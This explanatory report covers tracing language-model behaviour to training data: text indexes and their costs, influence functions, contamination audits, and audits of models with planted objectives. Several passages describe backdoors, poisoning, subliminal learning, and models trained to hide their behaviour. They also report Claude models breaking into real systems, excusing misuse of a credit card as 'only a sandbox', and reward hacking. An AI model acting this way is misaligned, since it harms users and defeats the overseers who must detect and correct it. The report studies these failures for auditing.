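Public search tools for training data are a few years old. The ROOTS search tool (2023) offered exact and fuzzy search over the 1.6 terabytes of multilingual text used to train BLOOM, an open model. *Koala* (Vu, He and colleagues, 2023) used an FM-index to cover the public part of the training data for Meta's OPT model, which was less than a terabyte. The paper reports that a single processor core could build the index in about six days, and that the index took up roughly two thirds of the space of the raw text. Infini-gram mini later used the same method at about fifty times the scale.

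Ruckdeschel and colleagues report that two of these services, the ROOTS index and the later What's In My Big Data, are either no longer public or available only to people who host them themselves.

Infini-gram is still available as a public service, which Ruckdeschel and colleagues used for their study. It covers the full training data of two OLMo 2 models and a smaller relative, OLMoE, and several open collections such as RedPajama and the Pile. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and demonstrations, lists infini-gram's web page as running. The Allen Institute hosts OLMoTrace, and SoftMatcha 2 has an online demonstration that searches a smaller English corpus of about 100 billion tokens.

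Infini-gram mini covers the most text. Its *API Endpoint* lists about 83 terabytes, including the monthly Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. The indexes take up 37 terabytes, and anyone can download them.

Most of these indexes cover raw material that many developers draw on, rather than any one model's corpus. Some researchers build a substitute for a corpus they can't see. For example, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses an infini-gram index of about 600 billion tokens of scientific papers, Reddit posts, fiction and news as a stand-in for pretraining data.

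Anyone who uses a public index as evidence should also record which version they searched. According to infini-gram's *CHANGELOG*, the service scheduled its index of the Dolma 1.6 collection for withdrawal in July 2024, soon after version 1.7 arrived. The *API v2* documentation for Infini-News, a search service for news articles, describes a better arrangement, in which every set of results includes the version of the index it came from.

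### What an index of a frontier-scale corpus would cost

No leading commercial developer has published the cost of indexing its own corpus, but the academic figures allow a rough estimate. A corpus of 20 trillion tokens of text, about twice the minimum that OpenAI states for GPT-6 Astra, would take up about 77 terabytes. This assumes 3.8 bytes per token, the ratio in DCLM, an open collection with 4.34 trillion tokens in 16.7 terabytes.

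Suppose also that a large server costs $15 an hour while it builds the index, that a smaller one costs $3 an hour to answer queries all year, and that solid-state disk costs $100 per terabyte per month. These prices are assumptions, and a developer with its own data centres might pay much less. If build time and index size grow in proportion to the corpus, the costs are as follows:

| | infini-gram | infini-gram mini |
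|---|---|---|
| Server time to build | 29 days | 84 days |
| Cost to build | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Size of index | 140 TB | 34 TB |
| Disks for one year | $168,000 | $41,000 |
| Query server for one year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Total for the first year | About $205,000 | About $97,000 |

The faster system costs less to build but more to keep. The developer could avoid the slower system's 84-day wait by splitting the corpus and indexing the pieces on separate machines at the same time. Xu and colleagues calculate that 75 servers could have done their 50 days of work in 19 hours.

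The estimate leaves out staff, backups, security and temporary disk space during the build. It also assumes that the developer still has the text in a usable form, which may be the harder condition to meet. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be $1 million to $2 million, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used a heavier engine, and even counting all their failed trials, they needed less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train Apertus. However, they indexed only a little over half as many tokens as the model trained on.

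Indexing only the post-training text for OLMo 2, which is 1.6 billion tokens, would take a few minutes at infini-gram's speed. The developer can add this index to an existing one without rebuilding anything, because infini-gram can search several indexes as if they were one.

At the other extreme, Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a thousand terabytes, would take 1,200 server-days. That would cost about $430,000 before storage, at the prices assumed here. The main legal obstacle to using these tools is also modest. The infini-gram software's licence permits use by universities and non-profits but forbids commercial use, so a company would have to negotiate a licence or write its own version of the method, which is well documented.

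Cost is therefore a weak objection to searching a corpus for exact text, whether the developer runs the searches or lets an inspector run them. Opening the search to the public would cost more because the service would have to handle far more queries, but secrecy and privacy are stronger objections to doing so.

### What exact matching misses

Yoneda and colleagues searched a large collection of educational web pages for "olympics gold medalist" and found it 838 times. An exact search for that phrase misses the 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist", without the "s".

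Capital letters and punctuation cause similar problems. Infini-gram mini treats "Fund" and "fund" as different strings. Infini-gram matches tokens, and the token for a word can change when a quotation mark comes before it. An investigator can avoid some of these problems by searching for several variants, but they have to think of the variants first.

SoftMatcha 2 looks for the variants automatically. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses have similar lists. Given "olympics gold medal", it first collects words similar to "olympics" and discards any that are not in the corpus. It extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold", discards the pairs that never occur, and repeats the process for "medal". Because of this pruning, the number of lookups roughly doubles with each word of the query instead of growing about fivefold.

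As a test, Yoneda and colleagues searched the same web pages for 2,564 questions from seven language-model benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 questions. Soft matching flagged another 36, and the researchers read these and found that 29 were real matches. In one, a maths problem about two numbers that sum to 25 appeared in the corpus with a sum of 139, followed by the solution.

The test shows that close variants were fairly rare in this case, but not how many looser paraphrases exact matching would miss. SoftMatcha 2 compares phrases word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States" and would miss most thoroughly rewritten sentences.

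InfiniSearch depends less than OLMoTrace on the exact wording of a model's output. Ruckdeschel and colleagues asked an Olmo model about vicarious trauma, the distress that can come from helping trauma victims. The model wrote that vicarious trauma can "lead to similar symptoms such as anxiety", and OLMoTrace matched those words to a document about nicotine and caffeine. InfiniSearch had a language model list related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" and "secondary traumatic stress", and then searched the same 4.6 trillion tokens for combinations of them. Its best results were mostly on topic. When the researchers ranked both tools' documents together by relevance, none of OLMoTrace's came higher than 46th.

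Broad search terms match too many documents. In a separate test on 301 questions with known relevant documents, the terms from the best language model appeared in 85% of the relevant documents, compared with 70% for the key terms of the question alone. But the model's terms matched about 3.8 million documents per question, of which 228 on average were relevant. After InfiniSearch narrowed its results to 1,000 documents, it kept only 39% of the relevant ones. The best system entered in the original competition kept 81%, but Ruckdeschel and colleagues say that system would be unusable on a full training corpus.

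Another approach gives each passage, rather than each word, its own list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for passages whose embeddings are close to that of the question. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a study that first searched a model's pretraining documents for the important words in a question and its answer, and turned to embeddings only if none of the documents it found was relevant. Searching by embedding can find a passage that shares no words with the query. But a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, cut into passages of 500 tokens, would need 40 billion embeddings, and a neural network has to compute each one. Yoneda and colleagues also point out that embeddings of whole passages capture the general topic but lose the order of the words. They would be more useful for finding documents about the fraudulent product than for finding the sentence that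 the assistant kept repeating.

Exact matching cannot find translated text, and SoftMatcha 2 works on one language at a time, so an investigator has to translate the query and run it again in each language. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched for the names of chemicals linked to weapons and found many documents in languages other than English, which a search in English alone would have missed. They found such documents even for rare terms whose only obvious connection is to weapons.

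These indexes contain no images. Xu and colleagues extracted the text from web pages before indexing it, so a diagram or scanned page is searchable only if someone had already converted it to text. Searching the pictures, sound or video that a model trains on requires separate indexes, which the cost estimate above doesn't include.

OLMoTrace also indexes the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, since they consist of text, and it will find a task whose wording a model repeats. But a model learns from these tasks by having its attempts graded, so what it learns may not resemble the text of the task. For example, if a grader gives higher marks to confident answers, the model may learn to sound confident even though none of the tasks contains a confident sentence. An investigator could search the tasks for every phrase the model used and find nothing, because the cause is a rule in the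 grading program.

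## Whether training data can be shown to have caused a behaviour

The most direct way to find out whether a training example caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without that example, as the provider of the imagined financial assistant could do with the planted endorsements. Researchers treat this as the ideal test and judge methods that need less computation by how well they predict its result.

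Even the ideal test, retraining the model without a given example, has problems. Testing every example separately would take one training run per example. Two runs on identical data also produce slightly different models, because training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so a small difference between the versions may be due to chance. If the data contains twelve near-identical endorsements, removing any one of them changes almost nothing because the other eleven remain, so each would look harmless when tested alone.

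### Estimating the effect of removing an example

Influence functions estimate what retraining would do, using only the model the developer already has. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to minimise its average error on the training examples. The error on one example is called its loss, and the gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if the parameters moved slightly in any direction. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero because the gradients of the individual examples cancel out. If an example is removed and training continues, the parameters move until the remaining gradients cancel out again.

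How far they move depends on the curvature of the average loss, which mathematicians record in a matrix called the Hessian, *H*. Suppose there are *n* examples, and *g* is the gradient of the loss on the example that the developer removes, *z*. The developer now minimises the old average loss minus *z*'s share of it, so at the new minimum the gradient of the old average loss must be about *g*/*n*. That gradient was zero before, and moving the parameters by a small amount *d* changes it to about *H* × *d*. Setting the two equal and solving for *d* gives the estimate:

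*d* ≈ (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ × *g*

A simple example is a model with one parameter that summarises the numbers 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on each number is half its squared distance from the parameter, the best value is the mean, 3. The gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will shift the parameter by (1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1, to 2. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true shift is −1.5.

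The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature from all three numbers, but removing the 6 removes a third of it. Dividing −1 by the remaining two thirds gives the true shift, −1.5. With a million numbers, this error would be about one part in a million. The error becomes large again when the developer removes many examples at once. Removing a fifth of the numbers makes the true shift 25% larger than the estimate.

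To relate this shift in parameters to behaviour, an investigator chooses a query, such as the sentence in which the assistant recommended the product, and multiplies the shift by the gradient of the query's loss. A positive result means that the model would have been less likely to write the sentence without *z*. Roughly, a training example gets a high score if learning from it and learning from the query would move the parameters in the same direction.

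Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind the formula, which is meant to estimate the effect of retraining without a given example. The formula requires a model that has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train that long, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The standard mathematical fixes make the formula usable, but it then estimates something slightly different.

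### Fitting the calculation to a large model

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. One solution, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 281 trillion entries to about 34 million. An extra pass over the training data then corrects the scale of this approximation in different directions.

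*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to use EK-FAC for this purpose, on four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The paper cautions that its scores concern pretrained models. In an incident investigation, they therefore help explain why a model could produce a response at all, but not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

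The other obstacle is the number of gradients. Each training passage has its own gradient, with one entry per parameter, and an investigator wants to compare the query with all of them. A method called TRAK shrinks each gradient by random projection, which replaces its billions of entries with a much shorter list of random combinations of them. Gradients that pointed in similar directions still roughly do afterwards, and the developer can store the short lists and reuse them for any later query.

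Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) took this approach furthest in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, with a method called TrackStar. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 160 billion tokens of its pretraining text, without first narrowing down the candidates. TrackStar reduces each gradient to a vector of 65,536 numbers and scales all the vectors to the same length, because otherwise long, irrelevant documents tend to dominate the results. It also gives less weight to features the queries share, such as the wording of a question template.

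These corrections made a large difference. When choosing from 19.6 million sentences, TrackStar scored 0.37 and the researchers' version of TRAK scored 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that the top result always states the fact in question. TRAK scored 0.40 when choosing from about 300 sentences, so a method that works in a small test can fail almost completely on a real corpus.

TrackStar's stored gradients take up 87 terabytes. An infini-gram index of the same text, at seven bytes per token, would take up about 1.1 terabytes. If gradient storage grew in proportion to the text, a corpus of 20 trillion tokens would need about 11,000 terabytes, which would cost $13 million a year at the disk price assumed earlier for text indexes. The computation would cost more than the storage. Calculating a passage's gradient takes about as much computation as training on the passage once, so preparing the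 whole corpus takes about as much as one pass of training over it. Building a text index takes a tiny fraction of that.

A large developer could pay for this once and use the result for years. Whether it should depends on how accurate the scores are.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

The usual measure of an attribution method's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove a random part of the training data, say 1%, retrain the model, and record its loss on a query. They repeat this with many random parts and use the attribution method to predict the loss each time. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models by loss in exactly the right order, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

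Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, report scores close to 1. Their method works backwards through the entire training run instead of approximating influence from the finished model. It calculates how giving each example slightly more or less weight would have changed every later step. It also keeps the random starting point and the order of the examples fixed, so it predicts how this particular model would have turned out rather than an average model trained the same way.

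MAGIC scored 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, because the calculation assumes a small change.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the sources of error in methods that retrace a training run. One important source was that most of these methods assume each training step follows only the current gradient, while developers almost always use AdamW, which also uses past gradients. A corrected version, AdamW-influence, predicted the results of retraining 10% to over 300% better. Their test was narrower than the one above, since they removed a single example from a single training step and continued the run.

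| Method | Model and training | Data removed | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, instruction fine-tuning | Random 1% | 0.97 |
| MAGIC | Small image classifier | Random 1% | 0.96 |
| Earlier methods | Same image classifier | Random 1% | 0.25 |
| AdamW-influence | GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | One example at one step | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| AdamW-influence | Llama 3.2-1B, instruction fine-tuning | One example at one step | 0.28 to 0.67 |

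The ranges in the table reflect the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The estimates were worse with larger steps and with more training after the example. Pretraining is therefore the hardest case, because a very long run follows any example seen in the first week. Chang and colleagues consider this kind of retraining test impractical for pretraining a large model, so nobody knows how high any method would score at that scale. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data.

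Each MAGIC query also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the financial assistant, a provider that already suspects the endorsements should retrain without them, which takes one run and shows whether they caused the behaviour. MAGIC would be worth the extra computation if the provider did not suspect any particular examples, because one calculation scores every example in the fine-tuning set.

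The computation needed per query is falling. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one backward pass can measure a mixture of several queries, and they reconstruct the scores for many queries from a smaller number of well-chosen mixtures. Their largest test was on a language model with 92 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the one Chang and colleagues studied.

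### Text that states a fact and text that teaches it

Chang and colleagues tested whether the documents that state a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, are the ones that most influence whether a model produces that fact. They compared TrackStar with BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents, on 5,415 facts and 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia.

BM25 was much better at finding sentences that state the fact, placing one in its top ten results for 77% of the facts, compared with 50% for TrackStar. The researchers then trained the model for one more step on each retrieved sentence and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average rise was 0.41% for BM25's sentences and 0.90% for TrackStar's. Even the sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%. In the full pretraining corpus,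 the difference was wider, at 0.83% for BM25 and 2.11% for TrackStar.

Some of the influential passages make sense on reflection. The model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, and the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. The model may have guessed a city in Ethiopia from the first name. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other results were noise, such as an advertisement for a comedy podcast that ranked as the most influential passage for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

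One weakness of the one-step test is that it could give a low score to the passage that originally taught the model a fact. The test measures what a finished model would gain from reading a passage again, and a model that learned the fact early in training may have little left to gain from a plain statement of it. Chang and colleagues suspect something like this happens with very common facts. They also found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew larger and trained for longer, so the mismatch between the passages that influence a model and those that state the fact may be smaller in today's best models.

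Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test in November 2026. They took a 4.8-billion-token copy of Wikipedia and removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half if that half was fairly rare. They then trained one model on the full text and another on what remained. They could be fairly confident that the first model had learned a fact from the removed sentences only if the second model had not learned it.

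There were surprisingly few such cases. The full model correctly answered about 660 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported well, and the second model still got about 400 of those right. It also got roughly 160 right that the full model had got wrong. The researchers suggest that removing sentences about one capital stopped the model from wrongly giving that capital as the answer for other countries. With the sentences about Warsaw gone, for example, the model could answer Prague for the Czech Republic. For the financial assistant, this means that deleting every document that names the fraudulent product might not stop the recommendations. If they did stop, the deletion might have worked indirectly.

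The researchers then used three influence methods to search for the removed sentences for the 261 facts that had disappeared. At best, 26% of the top ten results mentioned both halves of the fact. With a method closely related to EK-FAC, most of the other results mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. The methods did better on grammar. Up to 86% of the top results contained the right construction for sentences like "there are few cars", and up to 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". But BM25 found reflexives perfectly, because it only had to match the word.

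The researchers used small models and trained each one only once, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models. Their warning about using influence scores still seems right, because someone who relied on the scores to pay writers or assign blame could easily pick the wrong documents. A text search would be more useful to a court that wants to know whether a company copied a newspaper's articles, while a developer that wants to change what its model says might learn more from influence scores.

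### What auditors can find with the data and without it

A developer with a misbehaving model has little reason to predict a loss to two decimal places. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution by whether it helps developers make decisions about pretraining, and argues that attribution's distinctive use is explanation. Audits in which someone has deliberately hidden a behaviour in a model offer a similarly practical test, because that person knows the right answer.

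Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced a blind version of this exercise in 2025. Some teams trained models with hidden objectives, and others, with differing access, tried to discover them. Lamerton and Roger (2026) summarise the results in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, reporting that tools that examine a model's internal calculations could recover hidden objectives, but asking the model never worked under realistic conditions.

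Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an auditor could identify a model's planted behaviour without any training data. For *AuditBench*, they built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many different raw texts, raised this to 58.0%. Even that tool helped little with models that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and been trained more strongly not to confess.

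Each of these models learned its behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents that described it. An auditor who could open those files would probably have identified the behaviour within minutes. But this setup overstates the usual value of access to training data, because real training data rarely contains thousands of files about one flaw.

Lamerton and Roger made the search somewhat harder. They trained models to encourage political violence and other extreme acts, but only when a user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. Five ways of questioning the models found nothing unless the auditor already knew who the politician was. They then mixed the planted conversations into ordinary ones, making up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data. For each mixture, another AI model rated how worrying 100 randomly chosen conversations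 were.

In the first mixture, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted, compared with three of five in the second and one of three in the third. A sample of 100 should contain about twelve planted conversations from the first mixture, six from the second and three from the third, so the top rating caught fewer than half of them. Lamerton and Roger reasonably argue that finding one is enough to start an investigation, but with numbers this small, another sample from the third mixture could easily have produced none.

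Random sampling would be very unlikely to detect a more diluted attack. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger during pretraining, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In a corpus of 365 million passages, the size Chang and colleagues used, that is less than one passage in a million. An auditor would have to run a classifier that needs little compute over the whole corpus, or have some idea of what to search for. Auditors often get that idea from the model's outputs, so output logs and training data are more useful together than separately.

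### Data with no visible connection to the behaviour

An auditor could also read every training example without noticing what caused a behaviour. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct one model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes answers "cat", although its training data contains no words.

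If a model picks up a preference for cats from numbers written by another model with a strong preference for cats, no text search could find the cause, even one that handled synonyms and translations. Retraining without the numbers would still reveal it, because the preference would disappear. But this would identify the whole dataset as the cause, and it may make little sense to ask which of its 10,000 rows was responsible. The most useful record here would be of where the data came from, since knowing which model wrote the numbers explains far more than the numbers themselves.

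Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, mainly on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was weak when the addition was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, one version mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training. With no system prompt, it did so in 13%, not far above the original model's 9%.

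This makes it less likely that traits constantly leak from one generation of models to the next through synthetic data, but doesn't rule it out for commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose workings OpenAI doesn't disclose. LoRA is also widely used, so an attacker could exploit the effect, though they would have to guess the settings and the system prompt fairly well.

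### Tracing odd behaviour in Claude models

A behaviour is easiest to trace to training data when it still resembles its source. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic traced odd behaviour in the model to transcripts from published research. If a model repeats names or details that appear only in such transcripts, a developer can find the source with an ordinary text search.

In September 2026, after several of its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic published an investigation of one apparent cause. It calls this cause biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. A habit like this is harder to trace to training data because it has no characteristic phrase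 to search for.

Anthropic first used AI classifiers to look for biased reasoning in its models' attempts during reinforcement learning. In Mythos 5's training, the classifiers flagged 3.4% of attempts early on, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% near the end. Most of the flagged cases were mild. In 42% of them, the model had concluded that the tests wouldn't check whether it followed a rule. If training had been rewarding biased reasoning, it should have become more common, but the rate didn't clearly rise in any of the five models that Anthropic examined.

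That is fairly weak evidence against a simple explanation. Anthropic acknowledges that the rate of mild cases may have little to do with severe ones. Training could also teach a model a general lesson, such as that websites in its tasks are usually fake, without making the visible symptom more frequent.

Anthropic found some support for that second possibility. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's attempts, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one attempt, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Most of these cases came from a group of computer-use tasks in which flaws had made the intended solution impossible. The model was in fact in a simulation each time. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to assume they are in one when unsure.

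Anthropic could test this idea directly by retraining the model without the flawed tasks, but it reports a different experiment. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of alignment tasks, including impossible ones in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It then compared this version with the released Mythos 5 in simulated scenarios, using a scale from 1 to 10 on which higher scores mean more biased reasoning. The copy scored about 5.2 before the extra tasks and 2.8 after them, while the released model scored 4.1.

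This result, the most informative in the investigation, led Anthropic to conclude that leaving early versions of these tasks out of the released model had been a mistake. The company had worried at the time that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees preferred the version without them. The experiment identifies a remedy, but a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Anthropic says it found no definitive root cause and doesn't fully understand why Mythos 5 was so much worse than its successors.

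The investigation depended on records that a developer could easily have thrown away. Anthropic needed the attempts from reinforcement learning to measure how often the habit occurred, and the saved copy of the half-trained model to continue training it differently. Starting from that copy meant repeating only the later part of training, which takes far less computation than retraining from the beginning.

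A developer can also test a suspected cause by adding it to a model's training. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's grading to score well without doing the task as intended, contributed to its models' willingness to cross boundaries. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking and put it in a simplified simulation of an attack on the company Hugging Face. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models tested did. This kind of training can therefore produce such attacks, but the experiment doesn't explain what went wrong with Mythos 5, which was one of those eight models.

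## Checking whether a model saw the test questions in training

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to predict how a model will do on similar questions it hasn't seen. If the model saw the benchmark questions in training, which is called contamination, a high score may only show that it remembers them. OpenAI uses benchmark scores in decisions about safety and deployment, and contamination can bias those decisions in either direction. A model that has memorised the solutions to hacking exercises looks more dangerous than it is, and one that has memorised the approved answers to a safety test looks safer than it is.

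### The 13-word rule

Anyone with a searchable index of the training data can check whether it contains pieces of each test question. The pieces have to be long enough that they rarely match by chance. When OpenAI checked GPT-3 in 2020, it used runs of 13 consecutive words, called 13-grams, and many later audits used the same length.

Take this invented question:

> A baker sells 14 trays of rolls each morning and 9 trays each afternoon. How many trays does she sell in 6 days?

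The question has 23 words, so it contains 11 runs of 13 words. The first begins with "A baker sells", the second with "baker sells 14", and so on. A web page that copies the question matches all 11, and under the strictest version of the rule one match is enough to flag the question.

Suppose a page instead has "Each morning a bakery sells 14 trays of rolls, and another 9 go every afternoon. Over 6 days, how many trays is that?" The answer is still 138, but the longest run of words the two versions share is "sells 14 trays of rolls". That is only five words, so the check misses the paraphrase. If a page keeps the original wording but has 15 trays in the morning and 8 in the afternoon, the answer is again 138. The longest shared run is then the last 12 words, one short of the limit, so the check misses this page too.

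Matching shorter runs of text would catch more copies but raise more false alarms. Xu and colleagues found the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?" in unrelated dialogue. Answers are even worse search terms than questions, because they are often short, ordinary phrases. Vu and colleagues searched the public training data of Meta's OPT model for one correct answer, "plastic bags floating in the ocean", and found it ten times, but those matches may come from ordinary writing about pollution rather than from the test.

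At infini-gram's speed, checking 1,000 questions as long as the baker's would take less than four minutes. A developer without an index can list every 13-word sequence in its tests and search the corpus for all of them in one pass. But it would have to read the whole corpus again for each new benchmark, so an index is more useful for checking tests written after the model was trained.

### Why two audits of the same corpus disagree

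Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to check 24 benchmarks against entire corpora, including the open collection DCLM and web crawls from 2025. They took up to 1,000 test questions from each benchmark and searched for the 50-character string starting at each word. They called a question dirty if at least 80% of its strings appeared in the corpus.

Half of the benchmarks had substantial contamination. In DCLM, more than a quarter of the questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge, were dirty. The researchers had a language model examine the matching documents. For 82.6% of the dirty questions in DCLM, the correct answer appeared beside the question in the benchmark's format, and for another 2.1% it appeared in other words. In a crawl from January 2025, these figures were 58% and 6.2%.

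Newer tests overlapped less with the corpora, but the overlap grows as later crawls pick up their questions. None of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, were in DCLM, whose text ends in 2022, but three were in the January 2025 crawl. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, did not appear in any of the corpora.

The highest rate in the audit, 40.1% for the reading test SQuAD in DCLM, is the least alarming. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage instead of the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a web corpus was likely to contain them, and the test supplies the passage to the model anyway.

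A second audit, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026), found much less overlap. It used the 13-word rule to compare 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks with samples from four corpora, including DCLM. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items matched in any sample. The exceptions were MMLU, the science test SciQ and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. BoolQ had the highest rate, 11.25% in a collection of educational web pages, but its matches, like SQuAD's, can come from the passage.

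On the benchmarks that both teams checked against DCLM, the results are far apart:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Xu and colleagues: dirty questions | Kim and colleagues: matched items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 32.6% | 0.08% |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 32.3% | 0.02% |
| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects | 27.7% | 0.64% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 15.6% | 0.00% |
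| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.0% | 0.00% |
| HellaSwag | Likely endings to everyday scenes | 0.00% | 0.11% |

The main reason is almost certainly the sampling. Kim and colleagues looked at no more than a million documents per corpus, while the DCLM pool they later trained on had 630 million. If ten documents in that pool contain a certain question, a random sample of a million has about a 1.6% chance of including any of them, so counting the test questions in a corpus requires searching all of it. The different rules for flagging an item probably matter less. Kim and colleagues flagged an item for a single match, which for long questions should give higher rates than the 80% threshold.

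### How much contamination raises scores

A model may train on a test question without getting better at answering it. Kim and colleagues were studying whether training on documents with vocabulary similar to the tests raises scores, and copied questions might have explained their results. To check, they searched all 630 million documents and removed the 0.13% (about 800,000) that shared 13 consecutive words with any test item. Then they trained new models with 1.34 billion parameters from scratch.

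Cleaning the data barely changed accuracy. The average across seven benchmarks went from 58.3% to 58.8% for the model trained on randomly chosen documents, and from 62.4% to 62.2% for the one trained on documents with test-like vocabulary. Both changes are within the normal variation between training runs. Scattered verbatim copies therefore seem to have done little to raise these small models' scores, though any paraphrases were still in the data.

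Repeating a test many times in the training data greatly raises a model's score on it. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones, but those trained on around 100 copies scored near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero because the models had not learned any mathematics.

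A hundred copies of MATH made up about 2% of the text that the largest of these models trained on. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same share would take more than 140,000 copies. Larger models memorise more easily, so they might need a much smaller share, but other evidence suggests that contamination has less effect in a big corpus. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that even 12 repetitions of a question can stop having an effect if enough new text follows. Some of the effect remained when the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of adding new text.

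This makes a leak more worrying in post-training, because the datasets are small and little new text comes afterwards. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples.

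### Paraphrased and near-duplicate questions

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found contamination in Olmo 3's training data, almost all of which the 13-word rule would miss. They looked for semantic duplicates, training examples that pose essentially the same problem as a test question in different words. They searched by meaning, using embeddings of all the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data, and then had a language model judge the closest matches.

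They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every exercise in MBPP, a test of basic Python. The 13-word rule would have removed only 6.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP ones. Seven filtering methods together, including reconstructions of those used for Olmo 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, would have removed 10.87% and 0.57%.

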